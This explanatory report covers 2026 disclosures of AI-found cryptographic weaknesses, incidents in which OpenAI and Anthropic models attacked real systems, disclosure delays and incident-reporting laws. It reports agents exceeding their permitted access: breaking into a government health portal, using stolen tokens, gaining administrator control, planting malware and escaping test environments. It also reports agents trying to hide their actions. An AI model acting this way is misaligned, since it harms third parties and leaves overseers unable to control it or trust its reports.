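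The NSA issued the second jointly with the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The three confirmed that several companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography "currently in use", but said these did not present an immediate and widespread threat. They reached this view together with the companies, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. They also promised to give critical infrastructure providers, including those in finance, energy and health care, the information they need to upgrade, but set no dates.

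Late that evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly urged every organisation to migrate "as soon as possible". Matthew Prince, who heads Cloudflare, wrote on X that "we were briefed on something". He said it was a big deal and that he could not yet give the details.

For three days nobody officially said who had made the discoveries the government had referred to. Then Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement, dated 5 December. The two companies had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

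| | The lattice papers | The undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Who found them** | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| **What they affect** | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in theory | Some cryptography in use today, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| **Who learned privately** | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government; Cloudflare and British officials, at least in part |
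| **What the public received** | Four papers and a review by outside cryptographers | A warning and advice to migrate |
| **What stayed secret** | Possibly some lesser results, since Anthropic published the "most impactful" papers | Which methods are weak, how the attacks work, what they would cost, and when the companies found them |

The companies' statement included no mathematical proof that the withheld results exist, such as the one Google had published for its quantum circuits in March. The best outside support comes from Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's NCSC, who told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and "valid", according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. His confirmation is stronger evidence if British officials examined the work themselves than if they relied on the Americans.

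### A weakness with no maker and no patch

A weakness in the mathematics of a widely used cryptographic method violates three assumptions of coordinated disclosure: that a flawed product has a maker, that the maker can repair it, and that users are safe once they install the repair.

No vendor is responsible for the mathematics behind elliptic-curve cryptography or RSA. Thousands of companies have built these methods into browsers, bank cards, medical devices and power stations, and each has to replace them in its own products. Two computers can switch to a new method only if both support it, so a hospital that upgrades must often wait for the laboratory it exchanges records with to do the same. Even Anthropic's exception for flaws in technical standards depends on agreeing on a timeline with a vendor, and here there was no such vendor.

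Replacing cryptographic methods takes years. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to finish the move to post-quantum methods by 2035. In their most important systems, agencies must replace the methods that set up secret keys by 2030 and those for signatures by 2031, according to The Record (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). Two days after the order, the director of the White House budget office told agencies in a memorandum how to carry it out (Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

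Some equipment can't be upgraded at all. Many devices use a built-in key, part of their *root of trust*, to check their basic software when they start. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports the NSA's warning that these keys are particularly hard to change and that devices bought today without post-quantum protection may need costly replacement. The agency wants operators to isolate and monitor whatever they can't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten encryption*.

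Even a finished migration doesn't protect what an attacker has already recorded. Spies can store encrypted traffic that they can't read and wait for a method that breaks it, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. A recorded message is exposed if

year of the break < year of sending + years the message must stay secret

Suppose a hospital sends a patient's genetic test result in 2027, encrypted with an old method, and the result should stay private for 40 years. The hospital switches to a new method in 2030, but an eavesdropper who recorded its earlier messages learns how to break the old method in 2035. The eavesdropper can then read the 2027 result and everything else recorded before the switch. In contrast, patching an ordinary flaw before an attacker exploits it prevents the harm. Signatures are less exposed, because an attacker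 can't go back and install a forged update on a device in 2027. This is probably one reason the American deadline for keys comes a year before the one for signatures.

Such delays also change the best way to time a disclosure. Suppose a weakness does 1 unit of harm a year while the method of attack is secret and 10 units a year once it is public, and that migration takes five years. Publishing the method after 90 days, as for an ordinary flaw, leads to about 48 units of harm before the migration ends. Keeping it secret throughout leads to 5. A warning that omits the method but shortens the migration to three years reduces the total to 3, provided it tells attackers nothing. If it shows them where to look and doubles the yearly harm, the total is 6, and silence would have been better. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out messages that attackers recorded earlier and read later.)

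The case for what the agencies and companies did therefore depends on whether the warning speeds up migration and how much attackers learn from it.

Early signs suggest that some companies are responding quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Cloudflare brought its target forward to 2027 and that the networking company Tailscale is already switching. But two of these companies made the discoveries and a third had a private briefing. A water utility that has only the public warning may well react more slowly.

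The defensive measures may have given attackers clues about the weakness. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators of sensitive systems to find and remove several methods that are widely used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies. The day after the guidance appeared, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, an elliptic curve in common use on the web. These steps would fit a weakness in some elliptic curves, but they could also be routine cleanup, since the NSA has not approved the listed methods for such systems and does not call them broken in its guidance. Neither company nor any agency has confirmed a weakness in elliptic curves. Outsiders guessed at Meltdown in the same way, from an urgent change to Linux, and it is harder to hide which method is weak when everyone has to replace it in public.

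### Public messages that didn't match

People who tried to judge the danger from the public messages got different answers depending on which they read.

| | More alarming | Calmer |
|---|---|---|
| **How serious is it?** | The NSA: a "significant threat" | The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director: no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| **Is RSA affected?** | Prince: assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is vulnerable | The Financial Times: the flaws do not affect RSA |
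| **How soon should people act?** | The eight companies: "as soon as possible" | Britain's NCSC: early migration by January 2031, as it had already advised |

Reuters could not reconcile the two American assessments, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears*. They don't strictly contradict each other, because the joint statement denies a threat that is both immediate and widespread. That doesn't rule out a threat that would be widespread in a few years, or one that is already real for a few targets. The assessments also had different audiences, and an agency that must keep secrets for decades has more to fear from recorded traffic than someone paying for groceries. But the NSA signed both texts on the same day and could have briefly explained the difference.

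The messages about RSA can't both describe the discovery accurately. Prince may have meant only that everyone should replace RSA, which is sound advice anyway because a quantum computer could break it. The NSA's guidance supports the newspaper's account because it allows RSA with larger, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that can't yet be upgraded. That would be odd advice if the agency knew of a new attack on RSA. Still, the newspaper's report relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected methods on 5 December.

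Prince later deleted at least one of his more alarming posts and wrote, "We're not doomed", according to Reuters in The Standard. Musk, who had helped spread the RSA rumour, announced on 4 December that there was no immediate risk. On the same day Martin Shkreli, a former pharmaceutical executive, falsely claimed that somebody had proved that ordinary computers can efficiently solve everything quantum computers can. Such a proof would mean the end of RSA, and Mark Chen of OpenAI had to deny the claim publicly. With so few official facts available, most people could not easily dismiss such a hoax on their own.

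Foreign agencies made the problem sound less urgent than the Americans did. Germany's cyber agency had been examining the claim that a lab had cracked RSA, which suggests that it hadn't been told enough to rule this out. After the American warnings, it saw no immediate threat. Whitehouse said that about 70% of internet traffic in Britain already had post-quantum protection and that people should not worry about their bank accounts. Neither agency publicly objected to withholding the method, and both still recommended migration.

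Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, likewise reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. The companies' statement two days later doesn't refute them, because a weakness can make an attack easier without making it practical. Nicholas DiCola of the security company Zero Networks told Infosecurity Magazine that he thought the RSA rumour had prompted the NSA's advisory, but the companies have since confirmed that their own findings were behind it. The timing may also be partly routine, since Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that the NSA's own rules for these systems set a deadline of 1 January.

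### The market reaction

On 3 December bitcoin fell to its lowest price in two years. Shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose by more than 13%. Among quantum computing companies, shares in D-Wave rose by 13% and those in IonQ by more than 20%. Martin Moloney, deputy secretary general of the Financial Stability Board, said that regulators were struggling to keep pace with the threats.

A warning without details can also cause harm, as the fall in bitcoin showed. Most cryptocurrencies depend on elliptic curves, and holders could not check whether the weakness affected their coins. In March, Google had published a proof with its own warning to avoid this kind of harm.

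The price changes are weak evidence about whether partial disclosure was a mistake. Within about a day, traders had the NSA's warning, the calmer joint statement, the companies' appeal, Prince's posts and a week of rumours to react to, and nobody can tell how much each affected prices. If an attack on elliptic curves exists, a full description of it would probably have damaged bitcoin more. Silence might have spared bitcoin holders losses that week but left them worse off later. The rise in quantum computing shares is a particularly poor guide to the danger, because AI models found these weaknesses without a quantum computer.

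Selective briefings create a risk that someone will trade on the information, and the prices can't show whether anyone did. For some days or weeks, a group of unknown size knew that a market-moving announcement was likely. That isn't evidence that anyone traded on it, but a company that briefs a limited circle about cryptography should expect to be asked.

### Whether to withhold the methods

The sharpest objection from a mathematician concerned the lattice papers, which Anthropic did publish. Elliot Glazer wrote that the papers had not needed this "failed attempt at 'responsible disclosure'", and that everyone who had kept them secret for weeks had caused unnecessary panic. In hindsight he is right that the secrecy protected nobody, since the attack doesn't work at real key sizes. But Anthropic could not be sure of that until someone had tried to extend the attack, and a few weeks of outside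 review was a modest precaution. The mistake was that the review group became public about a day before its findings did, so people who had already heard the rumours learned that there was something to review but not that it was harmless.

Ciaran Martin, a former NCSC official, criticised the companies' silence during the rumours, which he said had made the situation "a clown show". Knodel instead blamed breathless commentary and argued that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Her advice suits journalists better than it suits the companies. By late November thousands of people were asking whether RSA was broken, and if the Financial Times is right, Anthropic and OpenAI could have said no without revealing anything useful. Knodel also wrote that "we are largely fine" two days before the companies confirmed other, undisclosed weaknesses. thezvi makes a similar point about critics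 who decided that nothing was going on because the lattice result was harmless.

The argument for secrecy is much stronger for the undisclosed weaknesses. Publishing the method would help attackers immediately, while defenders need years to respond. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, calls responsible disclosure essential when people need time to assess a discovery and protect deployed systems (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

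Companies that withhold an attack still have to decide whether to name the types of cryptography it affects. NIST has told organisations to start with "high-risk and critical applications and systems". An operator with hundreds of systems would find that much easier if it knew whether those using elliptic curves are in more danger than those using RSA. But naming the affected types would also show other researchers, some of them hostile, which problem is worth attacking. If AI models can find the weakness from that hint alone, the name is nearly as dangerous as the attack method. Outsiders can't judge whether they can, because that depends on how hard the discovery was, which the companies have also kept secret.

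CIRG makes a less risky request, that AI companies tell cryptographers what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. A long, failed attack on a method is evidence that the method is sound, and reporting it gives attackers little help beyond showing which approaches failed. The lattice papers included some findings of this kind. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported only that the weaknesses they found don't extend to the NIST standards, without saying how hard they tried to break those standards.

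### The reported request to suspend the research

On 3 December The New York Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. The Financial Times reported the same. According to Cornelißen's summary of both, the NSA wanted a small, separate team to do any further work in close coordination with the agency. Before the request, OpenAI had reportedly sealed off its cryptography research internally. The request followed the undisclosed discovery, came before the rumours and the public warning, and was unrelated to the lattice papers. The NSA has itself spent months using AI to test cryptographic standards and keeps the results secret.

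None of the three parties had confirmed or denied the request by 4 December. In a joint statement the next day, the companies did not mention it, but they defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release and agreed with Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took this as apparent confirmation that the tests are continuing. The companies could still have agreed to most of what the NSA reportedly wanted, since a small team that reports to the agency can go on testing models, and the companies said they had restricted access to the findings.

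Goldwasser argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a handful of companies. Two American companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which fits her view, although they haven't said whether they found the same ones. If adversaries will find the weaknesses anyway, defenders gain by knowing about them first. If the companies had never looked, nobody would have told the operators of hospitals and power grids to hurry.

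A pause can't prevent a discovery, as the argument shows, but it might delay one. If the leading American models are several months ahead, attackers without access to them may need that long to repeat the work, or less if the results leak. CBS News raises the possibility that thieves could steal code-breaking algorithms from the companies that discover them. Each new attack they discover gives thieves more to steal. The companies have tightened security around their most capable models, but both had models break out of test environments during the summer, so the risk of theft deserves more weight than they gave it in their statement.

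A pause would also help only if migration continued during it, and people migrate faster when they have evidence of danger. Another discovery may add little to that evidence, now that the NSA has told everyone to move. Testing the replacements is more valuable, because an undiscovered weakness in ML-KEM would affect everyone who follows the current advice. A blanket pause would stop that testing as well as the search for new attacks on methods people are already abandoning.

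Goldwasser's article also supports the companies less than their citation of it suggests. She credits the strength of modern cryptography largely to open inquiry, independent peer review and adversarial scrutiny. If research continues inside two companies and only the NSA and a few others may read the results, it would satisfy her demand not to slow down but would lose much of that scrutiny. The NSA also has competing interests, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A few independent cryptographers with access to the withheld results could check whether the weaknesses are as limited as the public has been told. CIRG, which reviewed the lattice papers before their release, already has people who could do this.

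## How soon have companies disclosed attacks involving their models?

Secrecy is harder to justify for an attack than for the cryptographic weaknesses, because the victim needs to know. In most of the cases below, an AI company's own model attacked real systems during testing or training. Several victims did not notice the attack, so they depended on the developer to tell them.

A long gap between an attack and its announcement may occur because the developer took months to notice the attack, because it noticed but waited to tell the victim, or because both knew and waited to tell the public. A blank cell in the table means that no date has been established.

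| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When victims or governments were told | When the public was told | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Espionage using Claude** | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | During the investigation that followed | 13 November 2025 | Anthropic |
| **Breach by an early Claude Opus 4.6** | January 2026 | August 2026 | By 9 September 2026 | 9 September 2026 | Anthropic |
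| **Three organisations breached by Claude models** | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 27 July 2026; one not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| **Australian Medicare portal** | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | By 24 September 2026 | Australia's prime minister |
| **Hugging Face** | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 20 July 2026, though Hugging Face had already detected the attack | 16 July 2026 (the attack); 21 July 2026 (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
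| **German wiki** | | | | 4 September 2026 | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| **Meta test incident** | | | | | |
| **Google test incident** | | | | | |

Without confirmed dates for the Meta and Google incidents, it isn't possible to compare those companies' speed with that of Anthropic or OpenAI.

The espionage campaign is the only case here in which outsiders deliberately used a model to attack. Anthropic disclosed it publicly in November 2025, about two months after noticing the activity in mid-September. The company reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. After noticing the activity, Anthropic spent about ten days tracing the operation, banning the accounts involved, and informing affected organisations and the authorities.

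### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or other personal information. Much of what the public knows about how the case was handled comes from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, released on 23 November and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

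The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. The company then took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The flaw the agent had used was still open, and exploiting it required no password.

At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address for security tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. Nobody at the agency noticed it until the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours later.

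OpenAI had in effect reported an incident as only a flaw. A technical inbox is a normal place to report a flaw, but an organisation that has been broken into must also find out what the intruder did and decide who else should know. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said his colleagues had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

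The Australian government was also slow to pass on the news. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline that evening. It rated the incident's impact as low. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email.

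On 18 September, a member of the responsible minister's staff noticed that OpenAI had promised to publish some incidents within six business days, and asked whether the Medicare breach would be among them. The agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese eventually announced the breach, and by 24 September the press had reported it, including Health Tech World in *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

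Kwon apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, saying "Our response here was not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but had learned that it was better to inform them "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

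Waiting for the facts was a poor reason for OpenAI to delay because Services Australia held many of them. After the agency received the email, its staff searched their own logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI had not reported. An earlier warning would have let them start this work in August and helped OpenAI learn the facts it was waiting for.

### Hugging Face published first

Hugging Face found the attack on its systems without OpenAI's help and published a notice on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. At the time, it had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible and had not finished checking whether the attack had affected customers. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and they could do so without knowing who the attacker was.

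The next day OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity in its own network. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face again, which replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. According to OpenAI, this and other matching evidence connected the two investigations. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its own probable role that day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

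Hugging Face learned who was behind the attack seven days after it ended. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, gives a figure of roughly ten days, measured from the start of the attack. Almost all of that time passed before OpenAI linked the attack to its models, and it went public within about a day of doing so.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to discover what its agents were doing. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet when they were not supposed to. OpenAI later found that agents had also used other people's exposed Hugging Face tokens that month, which it believes was unrelated. An alert on 27 June led staff to a cyber test in which agents were misusing an internal system, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator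 control of that system. It made repairs, and cyber testing resumed two days later. The company acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI released details of the July attack over five weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, saying the investigation was still under way, and that OpenAI promised a technical report when its review was complete. Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July. Forlini (2026) contrasted it with the seven bullet points OpenAI published afterwards, one of which disclosed that the models had also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI's 37-page report came out on 26 August.

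Because Hugging Face published early, it later had to correct itself. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how the July reconstruction added findings about customer content and later edits changed the stated length of the attack and an account of which outside parties had been involved. Dubach considers the first notice appropriately cautious. Warning users 11 days before the reconstruction was ready seems worth these corrections.

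Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that METR had received only part of OpenAI's data. The investigators found that about 700 agents had acted together and often tried to hide what they had done, which OpenAI had not mentioned in its first announcement.

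Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May and June or the discovery on 19 and 20 July. The outside review therefore helps readers check OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but not whether the company could have noticed the attack and told Hugging Face sooner.

### Breaches that Anthropic found in its records

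OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic began the review on Thursday 23 July and had identified three breached organisations by Friday. It notified them on Monday 27 July and disclosed the breaches publicly on Thursday 30 July, six days after discovering them. The two organisations it had reached had not detected the breaches.

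Anthropic announced the breaches while it was still trying to reach the third affected organisation. It withheld all three names and most of the test records, so the announcement did not expose the victims to embarrassment or further attacks. But the earliest breaches dated from April, and Anthropic acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have reviewed their records more thoroughly.

In one of the breaches, a Claude model put malicious software on a public website, where it was available for about an hour. The software ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that Anthropic counted among the three victims. Anthropic also alerted the website's operators, but it did not say in its July post whether the owners of the other 14 systems had been warned.

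Anthropic's fast review missed a case. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* (2026), Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the records because it wanted to disclose quickly, and the search overlooked a set of test runs with internet access. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. It announced this on 9 September and said it had notified everyone affected.

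Anthropic's explanation became less favourable too. In July it called the breaches closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as people intend. By September its investigation had identified "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task, as one of two recurring problems. This is a good reason to treat a company's first explanation as provisional, but not to delay the announcement, because the three organisations needed the warning whatever the cause was.

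Anthropic has promised METR wider access than OpenAI gave it. CNA reports that METR will be able to see records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information.

### Legitimate and self-interested reasons for delay

*Containment* can be a good reason to delay telling the public. If OpenAI had announced the Medicare flaw in August, attackers could have used it before anyone took the portal offline. But OpenAI also withheld the news from Services Australia, which needed it to contain the problem. Anthropic's public silence about the espionage campaign is easier to defend, because the company told affected organisations during its investigation and an announcement could have alerted the spies. These reasons justify the first ten days or so of silence better than the seven weeks that followed.

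Companies may also need time for *attribution*, or working out who carried out an attack. This explains why OpenAI did not admit responsibility for the Hugging Face attack before 20 July. It doesn't explain the Medicare delay, since OpenAI discovered that break-in through its own agents' records.

The victim's wishes explain little of the Medicare delay. Services Australia wanted a say over publication, but it could not ask for one until OpenAI told it about the breach. The email came 83 days after the break-in, and the public announcement followed at most two weeks later.

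Police sometimes want an attack kept secret while they pursue a suspect, but Hugging Face reported its attack to law enforcement and still disclosed it publicly. Kwon's reported explanations for the Medicare delay don't include a police request for secrecy.

The number of cases probably slowed OpenAI down. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was also spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, Information Age reports. Some delay is understandable at that scale, but OpenAI should have prioritised an open flaw in a government health website.

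The wiki incident is the strongest sign of a concern for reputation. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers and published their findings on 4 September. A day later, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, said OpenAI had chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI therefore can't easily blame slow detection, though its choice doesn't prove that it was protecting its image.

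A company's reporting habits can also delay disclosure for months without anyone deciding to hide bad news. In ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admits that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and that it often waited until it could put several cases into one report. It published six cases of unexpected model behaviour in mid-September and, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, had discovered some of them on 25 May.

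There is less evidence for the financial and legal motives. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the attack would raise questions of liability, and the Australian government is considering whether the Medicare breach broke the law. OpenAI was also preparing for a share sale, which it has since delayed. The legal risk and the share sale both gave OpenAI a motive to keep quiet, but there is no public evidence that either affected when it disclosed the attacks. Hiding a breach from future shareholders could also create legal trouble.

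On the available record, the Hugging Face delay was mostly a failure to notice the attack and act on earlier warnings. In the Medicare case, late detection accounts for up to 54 days of the delay before the email, and OpenAI's decision to gather more facts accounts for the rest. The company's testimony supports this reading. But Kwon had an interest in describing the delay as an honest mistake, and the Australian emails don't show what OpenAI's staff discussed internally in August.

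OpenAI has since set a target of publishing cases of model misbehaviour within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they need a closer look. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* adds that more complicated cases, particularly those involving third parties, follow a slower track. The slower track makes sense for public announcements, because a victim may need time to repair its systems. But if private warnings followed the same schedule, the organisations that most urgently need the information would wait the longest.

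Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would now notify victims before it fully understood what had happened. The company also monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for forbidden internet use. He said that in the week before he testified, this had allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours.

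## What must be reported by law, and who may read it?

OpenAI set its own target of publishing reports of model misbehaviour within six business days, and it can change that target. Governments have also set reporting deadlines, some for AI companies and others for firms that make software or run services such as power grids. Most of these duties begin only after an attacker has exploited a flaw or somebody has suffered harm. If an AI company's model finds a dangerous flaw that nobody has exploited, the company can usually decide whom to tell.

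The table lists the main duties as of December 2026.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority | Anonymised totals each year from 2027 |
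| **New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027)** | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; police or similar for the 24-hour report | Anonymised totals each year from 2028 |
| **Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027)** | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's emergency agency and attorney general; police or similar for the 24-hour report | Anonymised totals each year from 2029 |
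| **All three states** | Release of a new frontier model | On or before release | The public | A report, possibly with redactions |
| **All three states** | An assessment of catastrophic risk from a model's use inside the company | Normally every three months | The state authority | Nothing |
| **EU AI Act and its code of practice** | A "serious incident" | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically |
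| **EU Cyber Resilience Act** | Attackers use a flaw in a product, or a severe incident affects its security | 24 hours, with more detail within 72 | A national response team and ENISA | A warning to affected users |
| **EU NIS2 Directive** | A significant incident at an operator of important services | 24 hours, with more detail within 72 | A national response team or regulator | An announcement if the authority thinks it necessary |
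| **US CIRCIA rule (not yet in force)** | A substantial incident at an operator of critical infrastructure; a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | CISA | No access to individual reports |
| **US securities rule** | An incident that a listed company judges important to investors | Four business days after that judgement | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The whole filing |
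| **China's vulnerability rules** | A maker learns of a flaw in its product | Two days | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Usually nothing until a fix exists |

### What counts as an incident in the American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of several listed things, such as escaping its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight.

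Companies have to report a *critical safety incident*, which can be any of four events:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

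Only the fourth kind of incident can happen before anyone is harmed. If spies copied the parameters of a model like Mythos, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident. The law may also not cover an attack on a power company in which a criminal closely directs the model, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful oversight.

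OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal caused no known death or injury, so it isn't one of the first three types of event. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to qualifying because outside investigators found that the agents often tried to hide what they had done. It would qualify if the agents were deceiving OpenAI itself and the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI would make that judgement first, and any report it filed in California would be confidential.

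New York's RAISE Act covers the same four events. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it is closer to California's law than the original was, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. California gives a company 15 days from when it discovers an incident. New York gives it 72 hours, which can start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). A company therefore can't wait until it has finished investigating to report, as OpenAI did before emailing Services Australia.

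The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also starts the 72 hours when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). In New York and Illinois, a company that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Since the penalties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, a first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Publicity from a lawsuit by the state's attorney general may harm the company more than the penalty.

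### What the public can read, and what companies may remove

California requires large developers to publish a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how involved outside testers were. A system card can serve as this report. New York and Illinois have nearly identical rules, though Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

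The duty to publish begins when a company makes a model available for others to use, unless it does so mainly to have the model developed or evaluated. Anthropic probably came under this duty when it gave Mythos Preview to Glasswing's partners, because they used it for their own security work. Whether or not it had to, Anthropic published a system card. But a company that keeps a model for its own staff doesn't have to publish anything about it. This apparently applied to the unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models that found weaknesses in cryptography.

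Large developers send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments for models used only internally, normally every three months. In California a company may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the state in writing, while in New York the office must agree to the change. The summaries are confidential, and the authorities must restrict them to staff who need or are authorised to see them.

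All three laws let companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the full text for five years. These rules would clearly allow Anthropic to remove the details of an unpatched flaw. The trade secrets ground is much looser, and a company could try to use it to withhold embarrassing test results.

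Illinois will have the best check on redactions. Starting in 2028, an independent auditor must examine each large developer every year, with access to the unredacted documents. The company has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a redacted copy and a summary. Auditors check whether the company followed the law and its own framework, but they don't have to test the model themselves.

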